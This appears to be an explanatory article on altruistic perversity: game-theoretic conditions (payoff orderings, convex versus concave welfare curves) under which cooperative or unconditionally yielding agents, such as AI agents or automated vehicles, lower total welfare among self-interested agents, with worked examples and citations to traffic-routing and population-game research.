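# Can cooperative AI agents that yield to others make collective outcomes worse? Altruistic perversity in mixed populations

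## What is compared: cooperative agents, self-interested agents and the all-selfish baseline

Altruistic perversity is a result in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome for each agent depends on what the others do. It concerns populations that mix selfish agents, who consider only their own payoff, with altruistic agents, who try to raise everyone's. In some games, the altruistic agents leave the population as a whole worse off than it would be if everyone were selfish.

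Cooperative AI agents could make collective outcomes worse when they share resources with self-interested people or with other AI agents, under conditions that a designer can state and check. Whether they do also depends heavily on what "cooperative" means, since the word covers at least three designs that act differently in the same situation.

### Two agents and one slot

Suppose two agents each have a job to run and want the same hour on a shared machine. Each can take, which means claiming the whole hour, or yield, which means asking only for whatever time is left. If both yield, the machine divides the hour cleanly. If both take, the jobs get in each other's way and both run slowly. If only one takes, its job runs straight through while the other waits. This is a game in the technical sense: it has agents, actions open to them, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions,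 a number for how good the outcome is for that agent. Four numbers cover every case, written here as payoffs to "me":

| | You yield | You take |
|---|---|---|
| **I yield** | R | S |
| **I take** | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas* explains that these names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

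*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) gives an example with R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2. A self-interested agent picks the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Against a yielder, it earns 6 by taking and 3 by yielding. Against a taker, it earns 2 by taking and 1 by yielding. It therefore takes in both cases, and two such agents get 2 each. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could better achieve its own aim by changing only its own action. The definition refers to each agent's aim because some agents considered later aim at something other than their own payoff.

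Total welfare is the sum (or the average) of all payoffs, including the cooperative agents' own. For this pair, the sum is 4 when both take, 6 when both yield and 7 when exactly one yields. Universal yielding is better than universal taking here, but it falls short of the best outcome. It falls short whenever S + T is larger than 2R, and *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* works out a version of the same point for the game of Chicken.

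The order of the four numbers determines what kind of game the agents are in:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma: T > R > P > S.** A self-interested agent takes whatever the other does, although both would gain if both yielded. The game dates from 1950, when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry recounts, Flood and Dresher had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.
- **Chicken, also called Snowdrift or Hawk-Dove: T > R > S > P.** Suppose a collision crashes both jobs. Waiting is now better than colliding, and a self-interested agent does the opposite of what it expects from the other.
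- **Stag hunt: R > T > P > S**, the ranking that *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* sets beside the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the two jobs read the same data and run faster side by side than either would alone. A self-interested agent now yields if it expects the other to yield, and takes if it expects the other to take.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) treats these games as representatives of three classes: those with one dominant action, those that reward doing the opposite of the other player, and those that reward matching the other player.

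### Three designs called cooperative

Hill and colleagues also use the payoffs R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it describes a different sort of machine, where colliding jobs hardly slow each other down and a job that waits behind another loses nearly everything. Developers could reasonably describe each of the following agents as cooperative.

An **unconditional yielder** gives way or shares regardless of what the others do or how this affects total welfare. When it meets a self-interested agent, which takes, the yielder gets 1 and the other agent gets 22. Their total of 23 is less than the 40 that two self-interested agents would get together.

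An **altruist** picks the action that gives the highest total welfare, taking the others' current actions as fixed. Opposite a taker, it takes, because the total is 40 if it takes and 23 if it yields. Opposite a yielder, it yields, because the total is 42 if it yields and 23 if it takes. Two altruists can therefore both take, since either one would lower the total from 40 to 23 by switching alone.

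A **planner** is one decision-maker that directs all the cooperative agents together and anticipates how self-interested agents will respond. If it controls both agents, it has both yield, for a total of 42. If it controls one and the other is self-interested, it has its own agent take. Traffic researchers call this Stackelberg routing. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) describes a planner that routes some fraction of the traffic to minimise the total congestion that results after the remaining drivers choose selfishly. A planner that knows the game well can also fall back on having its agents act exactly as self-interested ones would. The outcome is then no worse than if every agent were self-interested, provided everyone else settles where they would have settled anyway.

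The altruist's calculation is slightly different in a congestion game, where agents choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, that get slower or costlier as more agents use them. If a resource has delay ℓ(x) when x units of traffic use it, a self-interested agent counts only its own delay, ℓ(x), while an altruist counts ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x), which adds the extra delay its presence imposes on everyone already there. If a server's delay equals its load, the altruist therefore treats a load of 5 as a delay of 10.

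Altruism can also be partial. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives each player a perceived cost of (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the cost to society, so α = 0 is pure selfishness and α = 1 is pure altruism.

The published theorems on altruistic perversity concern altruists in this strict sense, who have to know the payoffs and how many others are yielding at the moment. An AI agent instructed only to be considerate to other users has no particular reason to work these out, and may just give way. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) provides some evidence of this. In its experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four two-player games under five different cover stories, with 300 runs of each combination for each model. When the story was a chat between friends,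 cooperation went up in every game and for every model, whereas an altruist would have considered the payoffs first. The evidence is weak because those models are long out of date and because, under most of the other stories, GPT-4 did respond to the payoffs, cooperating in two of the games and defecting in the other two.

### The all-selfish baseline

Altruistic perversity occurs when total welfare at equilibrium is lower in the mixed population than in the all-selfish baseline, which is the same game with every cooperative agent replaced by a self-interested one. In Brown's traffic version, the replacement drivers have the same roads, delay functions and permitted routes as the cooperative drivers.

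To see harm from altruists, as opposed to yielders, it helps to move from a pair to a large population whose members meet at random. Let u be the share who yield. A yielder then earns Ru + S(1 − u) on average and a taker earns Tu + P(1 − u), so that average welfare is

W(u) = u[Ru + S(1 − u)] + (1 − u)[Tu + P(1 − u)].

With the payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20, self-interested agents all take and average 20 each. Hill and colleagues show that once altruists make up about 47% of the population or more, there is another equilibrium in which about 47% of all agents yield. The average there is roughly 16, about 20% below the all-selfish baseline. Self-interested agents keep taking, and the altruists don't switch because, at exactly that point, one yielder more or fewer makes no difference to the total. The same population also has better equilibria, including the one in which everybody takes, and whether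 it would ever settle at the bad one is a separate question.

The perversity index is the worst-case ratio of the mixed outcome to the all-selfish one. In traffic research, where the outcome is a cost such as delay, a value above 1 means harm, but Hill and colleagues measure welfare, so in their work harm is a value below 1. A reader who applies one paper's convention to the other will mistake harm for improvement. Percentage changes from the all-selfish baseline avoid this confusion, since an index of 1.25 for delay becomes 25% more delay and an index of 0.8 for welfare becomes 20% less welfare.

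In the traffic papers, the worst-case index usually covers a whole class of networks, so it gives an upper limit for the class, not a forecast for any one road system. In the two-action games, it covers a single game but divides the worst mixed equilibrium by the best all-selfish one, which can mislead in a stag hunt. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, self-interested agents can settle on everyone yielding, for 4 each, or on everyone taking, for 2 each, so the index is 0.5 even with no altruists. A fair test for a stag hunt compares worst with worst or best with best. The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because it has only one all-selfish equilibrium. The standard models of traffic with very many small drivers also avoid it because, as Brown notes, every all-selfish equilibrium has the same total cost.

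The price of anarchy, a better-known measure, is instead the ratio of total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. It indicates how much a controller with power over everybody could hope to gain. The perversity index is closer to the decision a developer faces. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) describes this decision for someone designing the routing policy for a fleet of self-driving cars. If the fleet were all of the traffic, altruistic routing would remove the inefficiency entirely. Because the fleet is only part of the traffic, the designer needs to know whether altruistic cars will do better or worse than selfish ones would in their place.

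Comparing a population with the optimum can give a very different result from comparing it with the all-selfish baseline. In a large population with the earlier payoffs of 3, 1, 6 and 2, where half the agents are altruists and all the altruists yield, average welfare is 3, up from 2 in the baseline. The best achievable average is 3.125, reached when three quarters of the population yields. The population is therefore 4% below the optimum but 50% above the baseline, so the altruists' effect should not be called harm.

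### From altruistic drivers to altruistic perversity

Economists had noticed that good intentions can backfire before the term "altruistic perversity" existed. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) used a simple game-theoretic model to identify two ways this can happen. Altruistic preferences can create coordination problems that selfish agents do not have. Even without coordination problems, total welfare can be lower when agents care somewhat about others but more about themselves.

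Early work on traffic was more encouraging. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, modelled drivers who weigh both a route's delay and the delay they cause others. They proved that if every driver gives the altruistic part a weight of at least β, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network. When drivers differ in their altruism, they proved the same bound for the average weight, but only on networks of parallel links. These bounds limit how far the outcome can be from the optimum, but they don't establish whether a given network does worse than it would with selfish drivers. Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi (2008), in *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games*, reported that, paradoxically, a user can improve its own performance by becoming more cooperative while the others' level of cooperation stays the same.

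Chen and colleagues built on a tight bound for congestion games with a finite number of equally altruistic players and linear costs. The bound is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), where α is the level of altruism, and it rises from 2.5 under pure selfishness to 3 under pure altruism. Because the bound is tight, some game in the class must have a worst equilibrium with a higher total cost when players are altruistic than when they are selfish. The bound on the best equilibrium, however, improves as altruism grows. Altruism also does not worsen the worst-case bound in every class of games. In the simple case of scheduling jobs on machines, where a share α of the players are fully altruistic and the rest fully selfish, their bound falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

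The comparison with the all-selfish baseline came out of research on road tolls. A marginal-cost toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others. Drivers who respond fully to the toll therefore choose routes as altruists would, while those who ignore it choose selfishly, so a toll that only some drivers heed produces a mixed population. Brown and Marden drew this connection in *Fundamental Limits of Locally-Computed Incentives in Network Routing* (2017) and gave an example in which two units of traffic cross a small network. Without tolls, the total delay is 4, the lowest possible. With tolls that half the drivers ignore, the traffic can settle at a total delay of 5, which is 25% worse. They concluded that altruism by some, but not all, users can be socially harmful.

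Their later paper, *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), named and formally defined the perversity index. It also proved a general result about schemes that set each road's toll from that road's characteristics alone. If drivers vary enough in how they respond, any such scheme that improves the worst case over all networks must make some network worse than it would be with no tolls.

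Brown then removed the tolls and studied altruistic self-driving cars among selfish commuters, deriving exact limits on the harm for one family of networks. The phrase "altruistic perversity" comes from Hill and colleagues, who moved from roads to every symmetric game in which a large population chooses between two actions. They linked the possibility of harm to the shape of total welfare as more agents yield, which can be determined from the game's four payoffs.

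## Testing the shape of total welfare when agents have two choices

Altruists can leave a population about 20% worse off in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20, but they can raise its welfare by half in one with payoffs 3, 1, 6 and 2. Self-interested agents take in both games. The effect of altruists differs because of the shape of total welfare, meaning how it rises and falls as the share of agents who yield goes from zero to one. The four payoffs determine that shape, so a designer can check it before knowing how many agents will be altruists.

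Hill and colleagues give the whole population a size of 1, which makes total and average welfare the same number. Multiplying out the earlier formula for average welfare, in which u is the share who yield, and collecting terms gives

W(u) = δu² + βu + P, where δ = R + P − S − T and β = S + T − 2P.

W equals P when nobody yields and R when everybody yields. Between these points, W follows a parabola, which is convex (a valley) if δ is positive and concave (a hill) if δ is negative. If the bottom of the valley or the top of the hill lies outside the range from 0 to 1, welfare only rises or only falls within that range as the share of agents that yield grows.

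### What the two coefficients measure

If both agents in a pair take, their payoffs add up to 2P. If one switches to yielding, the sum becomes S + T, a change of S + T − 2P, which is β. If the other then yields too, the sum becomes 2R, a further change of 2R − S − T. The second change minus the first is 2δ, so welfare is convex when the second yielder in a pair adds more than the first, and concave when the second adds less.

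| Payoffs R, S, T, P | Pair's total with 0, 1 and 2 yielders | Effect of first yielder | Effect of second yielder | W(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 1, 22, 20 | 40, 23, 42 | −17 | +19 | 18u² − 17u + 20 (valley) |
| 3, 1, 6, 2 | 4, 7, 6 | +3 | −1 | −2u² + 3u + 2 (hill) |

Biologists use the same algebra to study helping behaviour. In the model that *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* analyses, an altruistic act lowers the actor's payoff by C and raises its partner's by B, and if both partners act, each also receives a synergy term D. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* measures these changes from the payoff each individual gets when neither cooperates, which corresponds to P here. In those terms δ is D and β is B − C. In the valley example B = 2, C = 19 and D = 18, so an agent that yields loses far more than its partner gains unless the partner yields too. In the hill example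 B = 4, C = 1 and D = −2, so yielding helps the partner at little loss to the actor, but the benefit is smaller when both agents yield.

A designer who cannot write down the four payoffs may still measure average welfare in three trials, with none, half and all of the agents yielding. In this model, the average with half of them yielding is (R + S + T + P)/4, which differs from the midpoint of P and R by δ/4. In the valley example, the three averages are 20, 16 and 21. The middle one is 4.5 below the midpoint of the other two, so δ is 18. In the hill example, they are 2, 3 and 3, and the middle one is 0.5 above the midpoint. This method works only if agents meet in pairs. When many agents use a resource at once, the welfare curve can bend more than once, and three trials are too few to detect this.

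### How each type of agent moves along the curve

An altruist asks whether one more yielder would raise the total. With probability 1 − u it meets a taker, and yielding changes the pair's total by S + T − 2P. With probability u it meets a yielder, and yielding changes the total by 2R − S − T. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 2δu + β, which is also the slope of W. An altruist therefore yields where welfare slopes upward, takes where it slopes downward, and has no preference where the slope is zero. That happens at the turning point,

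u* = −β/(2δ).

The turning point of the total welfare curve is its highest point if the curve is a hill and its lowest if the curve is a valley. An altruist that looks only at the effect of its own switch cannot tell the two apart, because at either point switching makes no difference to total welfare.

A self-interested agent compares its average payoff from yielding, Ru + S(1 − u), with its average payoff from taking, Tu + P(1 − u). Subtracting the second from the first gives (S − P) + δu. As more agents yield, yielding therefore becomes less attractive to a self-interested agent on a hill, where δ is negative, and more attractive in a valley, where δ is positive.

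### Why altruists do no harm on a hill

Hill and colleagues proved that altruistic perversity can occur only if W is convex. Their theorem covers every game in which altruists and self-interested agents in a large population meet in pairs, choose between two actions and face the same four payoffs. They proved the equivalent statement that if W is strictly concave, the worst mixed equilibrium is at least as good as the all-selfish one. The proof has five cases, which differ in where W peaks, whether there are enough altruists to reach the peak, and what self-interested agents would do alone.

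The same argument underlies all five. Suppose total welfare rises to a single peak as more agents yield, then falls, and an all-selfish population would settle with fewer yielders than the peak requires. A mixed population cannot settle with even fewer, because self-interested agents would gain by yielding and altruists would also yield while welfare was still rising. It cannot settle beyond the peak either. Welfare falls there, so altruists prefer to take, and self-interested agents also prefer to take because they are well past the point where they would settle on their own. The mixed population must therefore settle between the all-selfish outcome and the peak, where total welfare is at least as high as in the all-selfish outcome. If self-interested agents yield too much instead of too little, the same reasoning applies in reverse.

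This argument extends to partial altruists, who weigh total welfare against their own payoff. When total welfare is hill-shaped, the share of yielders at which such an agent is indifferent between the two choices lies between the corresponding shares for a self-interested agent and a full altruist. Partial altruists may not bring the population all the way to the share that maximizes total welfare, but they do not move it away from that share.

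In the hill example, welfare peaks when three quarters of agents yield (u* = 3/4). As long as altruists make up less than three quarters of the population, they all yield and the self-interested agents all take, so each extra altruist moves welfare closer to its maximum of 3.125. Any altruists beyond three quarters take, which keeps welfare at the maximum, because average welfare would fall to 3 if everyone yielded.

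### Which games are hills and which are valleys

Rearranging the terms of δ shows which familiar games have which shape:

δ = (P − S) − (T − R).

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls T − R "greed", the motive to exploit an agent that cooperates, and P − S "fear", the motive to avoid being exploited. Welfare is convex when fear is larger than greed.

| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Shape of welfare | Can altruists do harm? |
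|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | positive | negative | always a hill | no |
| Stag hunt | negative | positive | always a valley | only if S + T < 2P |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | positive | positive | a valley if fear exceeds greed, a hill if greed exceeds fear | only if S + T < 2P |

**Chicken** is safe in the sense of the theorem, but altruists may do no good there either. Take R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, which gives W(u) = −2u² + 5u. When all agents are self-interested, half of them yield and average welfare is 2. Altruists always yield in this game because welfare keeps rising until everyone yields. But while altruists make up less than half the population, each additional one lets one self-interested agent stop yielding, so the average stays at 2. Once altruists pass 50%, no self-interested agents are still yielding, and welfare rises to about 2.6 with 75% altruists and 3 with 100%.

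The same flat stretch appears in a model of a highway weaving ramp, a short section where cars joining the road cross the path of cars leaving it. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) studies drivers passing through in the lane beside the ramps, who can stay in that lane or move over to avoid the conflict. In the cases analysed, too few self-interested drivers stay. In a numerical example, adding automated vehicles that a central controller directs to reduce total delay changes nothing until they make up about 60% of the drivers with a choice. Total delay then falls to its minimum at about 70%. According to the paper's formula, the first threshold is the share of drivers who would have stayed in an all-selfish population. Below it, self-interested drivers move over as directed vehicles stay, so the total number staying doesn't change.

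Individually altruistic vehicles produce much the same pattern as the vehicles directed by a planner. Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, simulated 1,000 vehicles on the same ramp, each adjusting its lane choice based on its own experience and degree of altruism. Total delay in this model is strictly convex, so welfare, which falls as delay rises, is hill-shaped. They proved that there is one equilibrium and that vehicles reach it from any starting mixture of the two choices. The proof assumes that all vehicles are about equally likely to stay, which does not fit a population of determined altruists and self-interested drivers very well. The simulation does not rely on this assumption, and it showed the same three stages of no change, improvement and levelling off.

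The ramp's total delay includes drivers who have no choice to make, so the ramp is not strictly one of Hill and colleagues' games. The hill-shape argument still applies, because staying becomes less attractive to both types of driver as more of them stay. The evidence is still theoretical. Wang and colleagues fitted their delay functions to a traffic simulator and caution that the functions suit free-flowing traffic better than queues.

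Welfare in a **stag hunt** always forms a valley, falling and then rising as more agents yield, so altruists can lower or raise it depending on how many there are. With R = 10, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 5, average welfare is 9u² − 4u + 5, where u is the share of agents who yield. Self-interested agents can settle on universal taking, for 5 each, or universal yielding, for 10 each. They yield only when more than five ninths of the others do. If they start out taking and 30% of the population are altruists who yield, the self-interested agents keep taking and average welfare is 4.61, about 8% lower than under universal taking. The altruists keep yielding because welfare is lowest when 22% yield, and beyond that point each additional yielder raises it. If 60% are altruists who yield, the self-interested agents join them and everyone gets 10. The 8% loss is attributable to the altruists because it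 is measured against the worse of the two outcomes that self-interested agents could settle on by themselves.

### When a valley does harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A convex W is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 10, S = 0, T = 11 and P = 3, welfare is 2u² + 5u + 3. This is convex, but its minimum is at a negative share of yielders, so each additional yielder raises welfare. Every altruist yields, and if altruists make up half the population, average welfare rises from 3 to 6.

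Harm also requires welfare to fall at first, which happens when β is negative, or S + T is less than 2P. This means that a lone yielder loses more than the taker it meets gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this condition also guarantees that the welfare curve is a valley. Because R is greater than P, welfare ends higher than it began, so if it falls at first, it must rise later. A designer facing a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore skip δ and check only whether S + T is less than 2P. If it is, altruists can lower total welfare once there are enough of them; otherwise, they cannot.

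Altruists can change the outcome only if their share of the population reaches the turning point u*, where total welfare is lowest. Self-interested agents always take, so only altruists might yield. If the altruists' share is below u*, any yielding lowers total welfare, so they all take, just as self-interested agents would, and nothing changes. If their share is at least u*, exactly u* of the population can yield, and at that point no altruist sees a reason to switch. Hill and colleagues found it counter-intuitive that a small group of altruists is harmless while a large one may not be.

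In the valley example, u* is 17/36, or about 47.2%. Welfare at u* is 20 − 17²/(4 × 18), or about 15.99, which explains the loss of about 20% and the perversity index of about 0.80.

The paper's general formula for the index in a convex Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 − β²/(4Pδ), gives the depth of the valley's lowest point, so it is meaningful only if u* lies between 0 and 1. For the harmless game with payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 3, it would produce a negative index. The proof excludes such games on the grounds that altruists would all take and leave welfare unchanged. Under the paper's payoff rule for altruists, however, they would all yield and welfare would rise, so there is no harm in either case.

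Checking only for a good equilibrium does not reveal the danger. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) asks how much altruism two agents need before mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Each agent values the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of the other's, which also favours equal outcomes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest sufficient α is log(T/R) divided by log(R/S). With R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20, this is about 0.015, so agents could sustain mutual yielding while giving each other's payoff less than a fiftieth of the weight they give their own. By this measure, the game appears almost free of conflict. But mutual taking also remains an equilibrium for every α up to 1, and the measure does not show which of the two equilibria a pair would reach.

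### How robust the harm is

The 20% loss occurs at a fragile point. If slightly more than 47.2% of agents yield, total welfare rises with further yielding, so the other altruists want to yield too. If slightly fewer yield, total welfare falls with further yielding, so the altruists all want to take. A real population, whose members act somewhat randomly, would not stay at such a point for long. Hill and colleagues left the stability of outcomes to future work, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the harm is a mathematical curiosity.

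There is also a second harmful equilibrium, in which every altruist yields and every self-interested agent takes. Hill and colleagues include it in their proof but say little about it. The figures below assume that altruists make up 60% of the population. They are calculated from the paper's model and are not results that the paper reports.

| Share who yield | Average welfare | Change from all-selfish baseline | After a small disturbance |
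|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (everyone takes) | 20 | none | returns to 0% |
| 47.2% (altruists split) | 15.99 | −20% | moves to 0% or 60% |
| 60% (all altruists yield) | 16.28 | −19% | returns to 60% |

The equilibrium at 60% is strict, meaning that any agent that switched would do worse by its own aim. A self-interested agent earns 22 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 21.2 by taking and would earn only 21 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 13 by yielding. An altruist judges by the slope of total welfare, which is 36 × 0.6 − 17 = 4.6. This is positive, so a single altruist that stopped yielding would lower the total. But if all the altruists switched to taking together, the average would rise from 16.28 to 20.

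Which equilibrium the population reaches depends on where it starts. Altruists who join a population where everyone takes will see that the first yielder lowers the total, so they will take as well. They would never reach the harmful equilibrium through their own reasoning, because 47.2% of the population, or nearly four fifths of the altruists, would have to start yielding at about the same time. Altruists who begin by yielding are already past this turning point, so they keep yielding unless more than a fifth of them stop together. An AI developer could create this situation by accident, for example by releasing many agents that yield by default and only later adjust to what they observe.

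Mistaken beliefs could have the same effect. Suppose all the altruists join while everyone is taking, but each believes that half the population yields. Each calculates that yielding raises the total, so 60% of the population does yield. When the altruists later observe the true share, it is higher than they believed, so they have no reason to stop yielding.

In the equilibrium where all the altruists yield, average welfare stays below the baseline of 20 until altruists make up 17/18 (94.4%) of the population, twice their share at the turning point. The average is 16 with 50% altruists, 17.92 with 80% (about 10% below the baseline), and 20.1 with 95%. The perversity index does not show this recovery, and stays at 0.80 for every altruist share above 47.2%, up to and including 100%. This is because it always uses the worst equilibrium, even when that is the fragile one at the bottom of the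 valley. The index therefore exaggerates the danger for populations that are almost entirely altruistic.

A population of only altruists has two equilibria that survive small disturbances: universal taking, with an average of 20, and universal yielding, with an average of 21. Neither is worse than the all-selfish outcome. But the altruists face a coordination problem that self-interested agents in the same game would not have. This is one of the two mechanisms that *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* identified. Purely altruistic groups can do badly in other models too. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, found that even in symmetric games such a group may have a lower social payoff at equilibrium than a selfish or even a spiteful one.

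Less altruistic agents cause a loss over a smaller range, but they can still cause one. Suppose agents in the same game give equal weight to their own payoff and to total welfare. Their own payoff always favours taking, so they yield only when more of the population is yielding, and their turning point rises from 47.2% of the population to two thirds. If such agents make up 60% of the population, they all take and do no harm. If they make up 70% and begin by yielding, they keep yielding, and average welfare is 16.92, about 15% below the baseline. In this game, only agents that put less than a twentieth of their weight on total welfare would take regardless of what others did, as self-interested agents do.

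## Agents that always yield, whatever the others do

An altruist stops yielding once further yielding would lower total welfare, and the proof that altruists do no harm when the welfare curve is concave (hill-shaped) depends on this. Unconditional yielders keep yielding past the peak, so they can do harm even on a concave curve. On a valley-shaped curve, they also yield on the near side, where yielding lowers welfare and an altruist would take instead. They can therefore do harm there in numbers too small for altruists to have any effect. The calculations below apply the welfare formula of Hill and colleagues to unconditional yielders, and are worked examples rather than published findings.

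### A loss that starts with the first yielder

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20, self-interested agents always take, so only the unconditional yielders yield. If they make up a share q of the population, average welfare is 18q² − 17q + 20.

| Share of unconditional yielders | Average welfare | Change from all-selfish baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.48 | −8% |
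| 25% | 16.88 | −16% |
| 47.2% | 15.99 | −20% |
| 75% | 17.38 | −13% |
| 94.4% | 20 | none |
| 100% | 21 | +5% |

Altruists would do no harm if they made up 10% or 25% of this population, but yielders harm it from the start. A developer who released yielding agents gradually would make the population worse off before making it better off, and the final gain is small.

The break-even point comes from comparing W(q) with P, the all-selfish average. The difference is δq² + βq, or q(δq + β). When β is negative and δ is positive, this is below zero for every share between 0 and

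−β/δ,

which here is 17/18, or 94.4%. Counting pairs shows what the threshold means. A pair with one yielder earns 17 less in total than a pair of takers, while a pair of yielders earns only 2 more. It takes eight and a half pairs of yielders to pay for each mixed pair, and when agents meet at random that ratio arises only once 17 of every 18 agents yield. The threshold is always twice the turning point, because a parabola climbs as steeply as it falls.

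In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the quick check for altruists therefore works for yielders too. Neither can do harm unless S + T is less than 2P. If the Prisoner's Dilemma is a hill, yielders may overshoot the peak, as they can when R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2, but they still leave the population better off than at the baseline.

The same threshold applies to a stag hunt in which self-interested agents start out taking and keep taking. In the earlier stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 0, 6 and 5, yielders lower welfare until they make up four ninths of the population. Self-interested agents would start yielding too only once yielders reached five ninths.

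### One-for-one offsetting and the unused slot

Hill-shaped welfare is not a safeguard in some games that resemble Chicken. Suppose two jobs can each claim the same hour on a machine. If both claim it, they crash and earn 0 each. If only one claims it, that job earns 4, and the other runs straight afterwards and earns 2. If both hold back, the machine sits idle for the hour, and both jobs run late and earn 1 each. The payoffs are R = 1, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0.

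As in Chicken, a self-interested agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The difference from ordinary Chicken is that S is larger than R, so a yielder is better off facing a taker than facing another yielder. Average welfare is

W(u) = −5u² + 6u,

a hill that peaks at 1.8 when 60% of agents yield.

If a share u of agents yield, an agent earns 2 − u on average by yielding and 4u by taking. These payoffs are equal when u is 40%, so a self-interested population settles there, and every agent earns 1.6 on average.

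Replacing a few self-interested agents with unconditional yielders changes neither the total share of agents that yield nor welfare, just as adding a few altruists doesn't in ordinary Chicken. If 10% of the population yields unconditionally, the share that yields out of self-interest falls from 40% to 30%, and welfare stays at 1.6. Hill and colleagues prove this one-for-one offsetting for altruists in an appendix. The argument doesn't depend on why the cooperative agents yield, because self-interested agents respond only to how many others yield.

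Offsetting ends once no self-interested agent still yields, which happens here when unconditional yielders reach 40%. Above 40%, each additional yielder changes the total.

| Unconditional yielders | All who yield | Both take: crash | One takes: slot used | Both yield: slot unused | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 40% | 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% | 1.8 |
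| 80% | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |

As the share of yielders rises from 40% to 60%, the extra yielders mostly prevent crashes. Beyond 60%, few crashes are left to prevent, and more pairs leave the machine idle because each agent is waiting for the other. At 80%, the gain is gone. If everyone yields, nobody uses the slot, and average welfare is 37.5% below the all-selfish baseline. If the yielders were replaced with altruists, those beyond the first 60% would take the slot, and welfare would stay at 1.8 however many there were.

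A designer can test for this without drawing the welfare curve, by checking whether S is larger than R. In an all-selfish population that settles on a mixture, yielders and takers earn the same, and a yielder earns an average of R and S. If everyone yields, each agent gets R, so universal yielding is worse than the baseline exactly when S is larger than R. In ordinary Chicken, R is larger than S, so universal yielding is an improvement, and because the welfare curve has a single peak, no share of yielders in between can do harm either. When S is larger, harm begins at a share of (T − P)/(S + T − R − P), or four fifths in this example. In practice, yielding is safe in this kind of game if two agents that both give way split the slot cleanly, but too much of it is wasteful if they deadlock.

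### Why simple giving is safe in a single meeting

Much of the theory of cooperation uses the donation game, in which an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since refusing always saves c. But δ is exactly zero and β is b − c, so average welfare is

W(u) = (b − c)u,

a straight line that rises with every giver. Each gift adds b − c regardless of who receives it or what the recipient does in return. If b = 2 and c = 1, a population with 30% unconditional givers averages 0.3, compared with 0 when everyone is selfish. The givers are exploited, but they do not lower total welfare in a one-shot game.

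So in the donation game, counting acts of giving also measures welfare. Studies that report only how much cooperation a policy produces are therefore enough to judge its effect on welfare in this game, but they can be misleading for games with a valley.

### How givers can remove the threat that sustains giving

Self-interested agents can sustain mutual giving if they meet the same partner repeatedly. Suppose a gift is worth b = 2 to the recipient and takes c = 1 from the giver, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a pairing lasts ten rounds on average. Every agent gives until its partner refuses, and then never gives again. An agent that follows this rule earns 1 a round, or 10 on average over the pairing. An agent that refuses from the beginning receives a single gift worth 2, so it is in each agent's own interest to give.

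Unconditional givers weaken this arrangement because they keep giving to agents that refuse. Suppose they make up a share y of the population and an agent can't tell in advance which kind of partner it has. Refusing from the start earns the agent 20 from an unconditional giver and 2 from anyone else, or 2 + 18y on average. When y is above four ninths, this exceeds the 10 it would earn by giving. Below that share, everybody gives and average welfare is 1 a round. Just above it, all the self-interested agents refuse and average welfare falls to about 0.44. With 50% unconditional givers it is 0.5, half of what a wholly selfish population could sustain.

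It would not help much either if the other agents could recognise the unconditional givers. They would exploit the givers from the first round while still giving to one another. With 50% unconditional givers, average welfare would be 0.75, which is better than 0.5 but still a quarter below the baseline.

This baseline is the best outcome that selfish agents can reach in the repeated game. They could just as well settle on never giving, and compared with that, unconditional givers improve the outcome whatever their share of the population. The harm arises when reciprocity already works and a developer replaces agents that enforce it with agents that don't.

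### The Samaritan's dilemma

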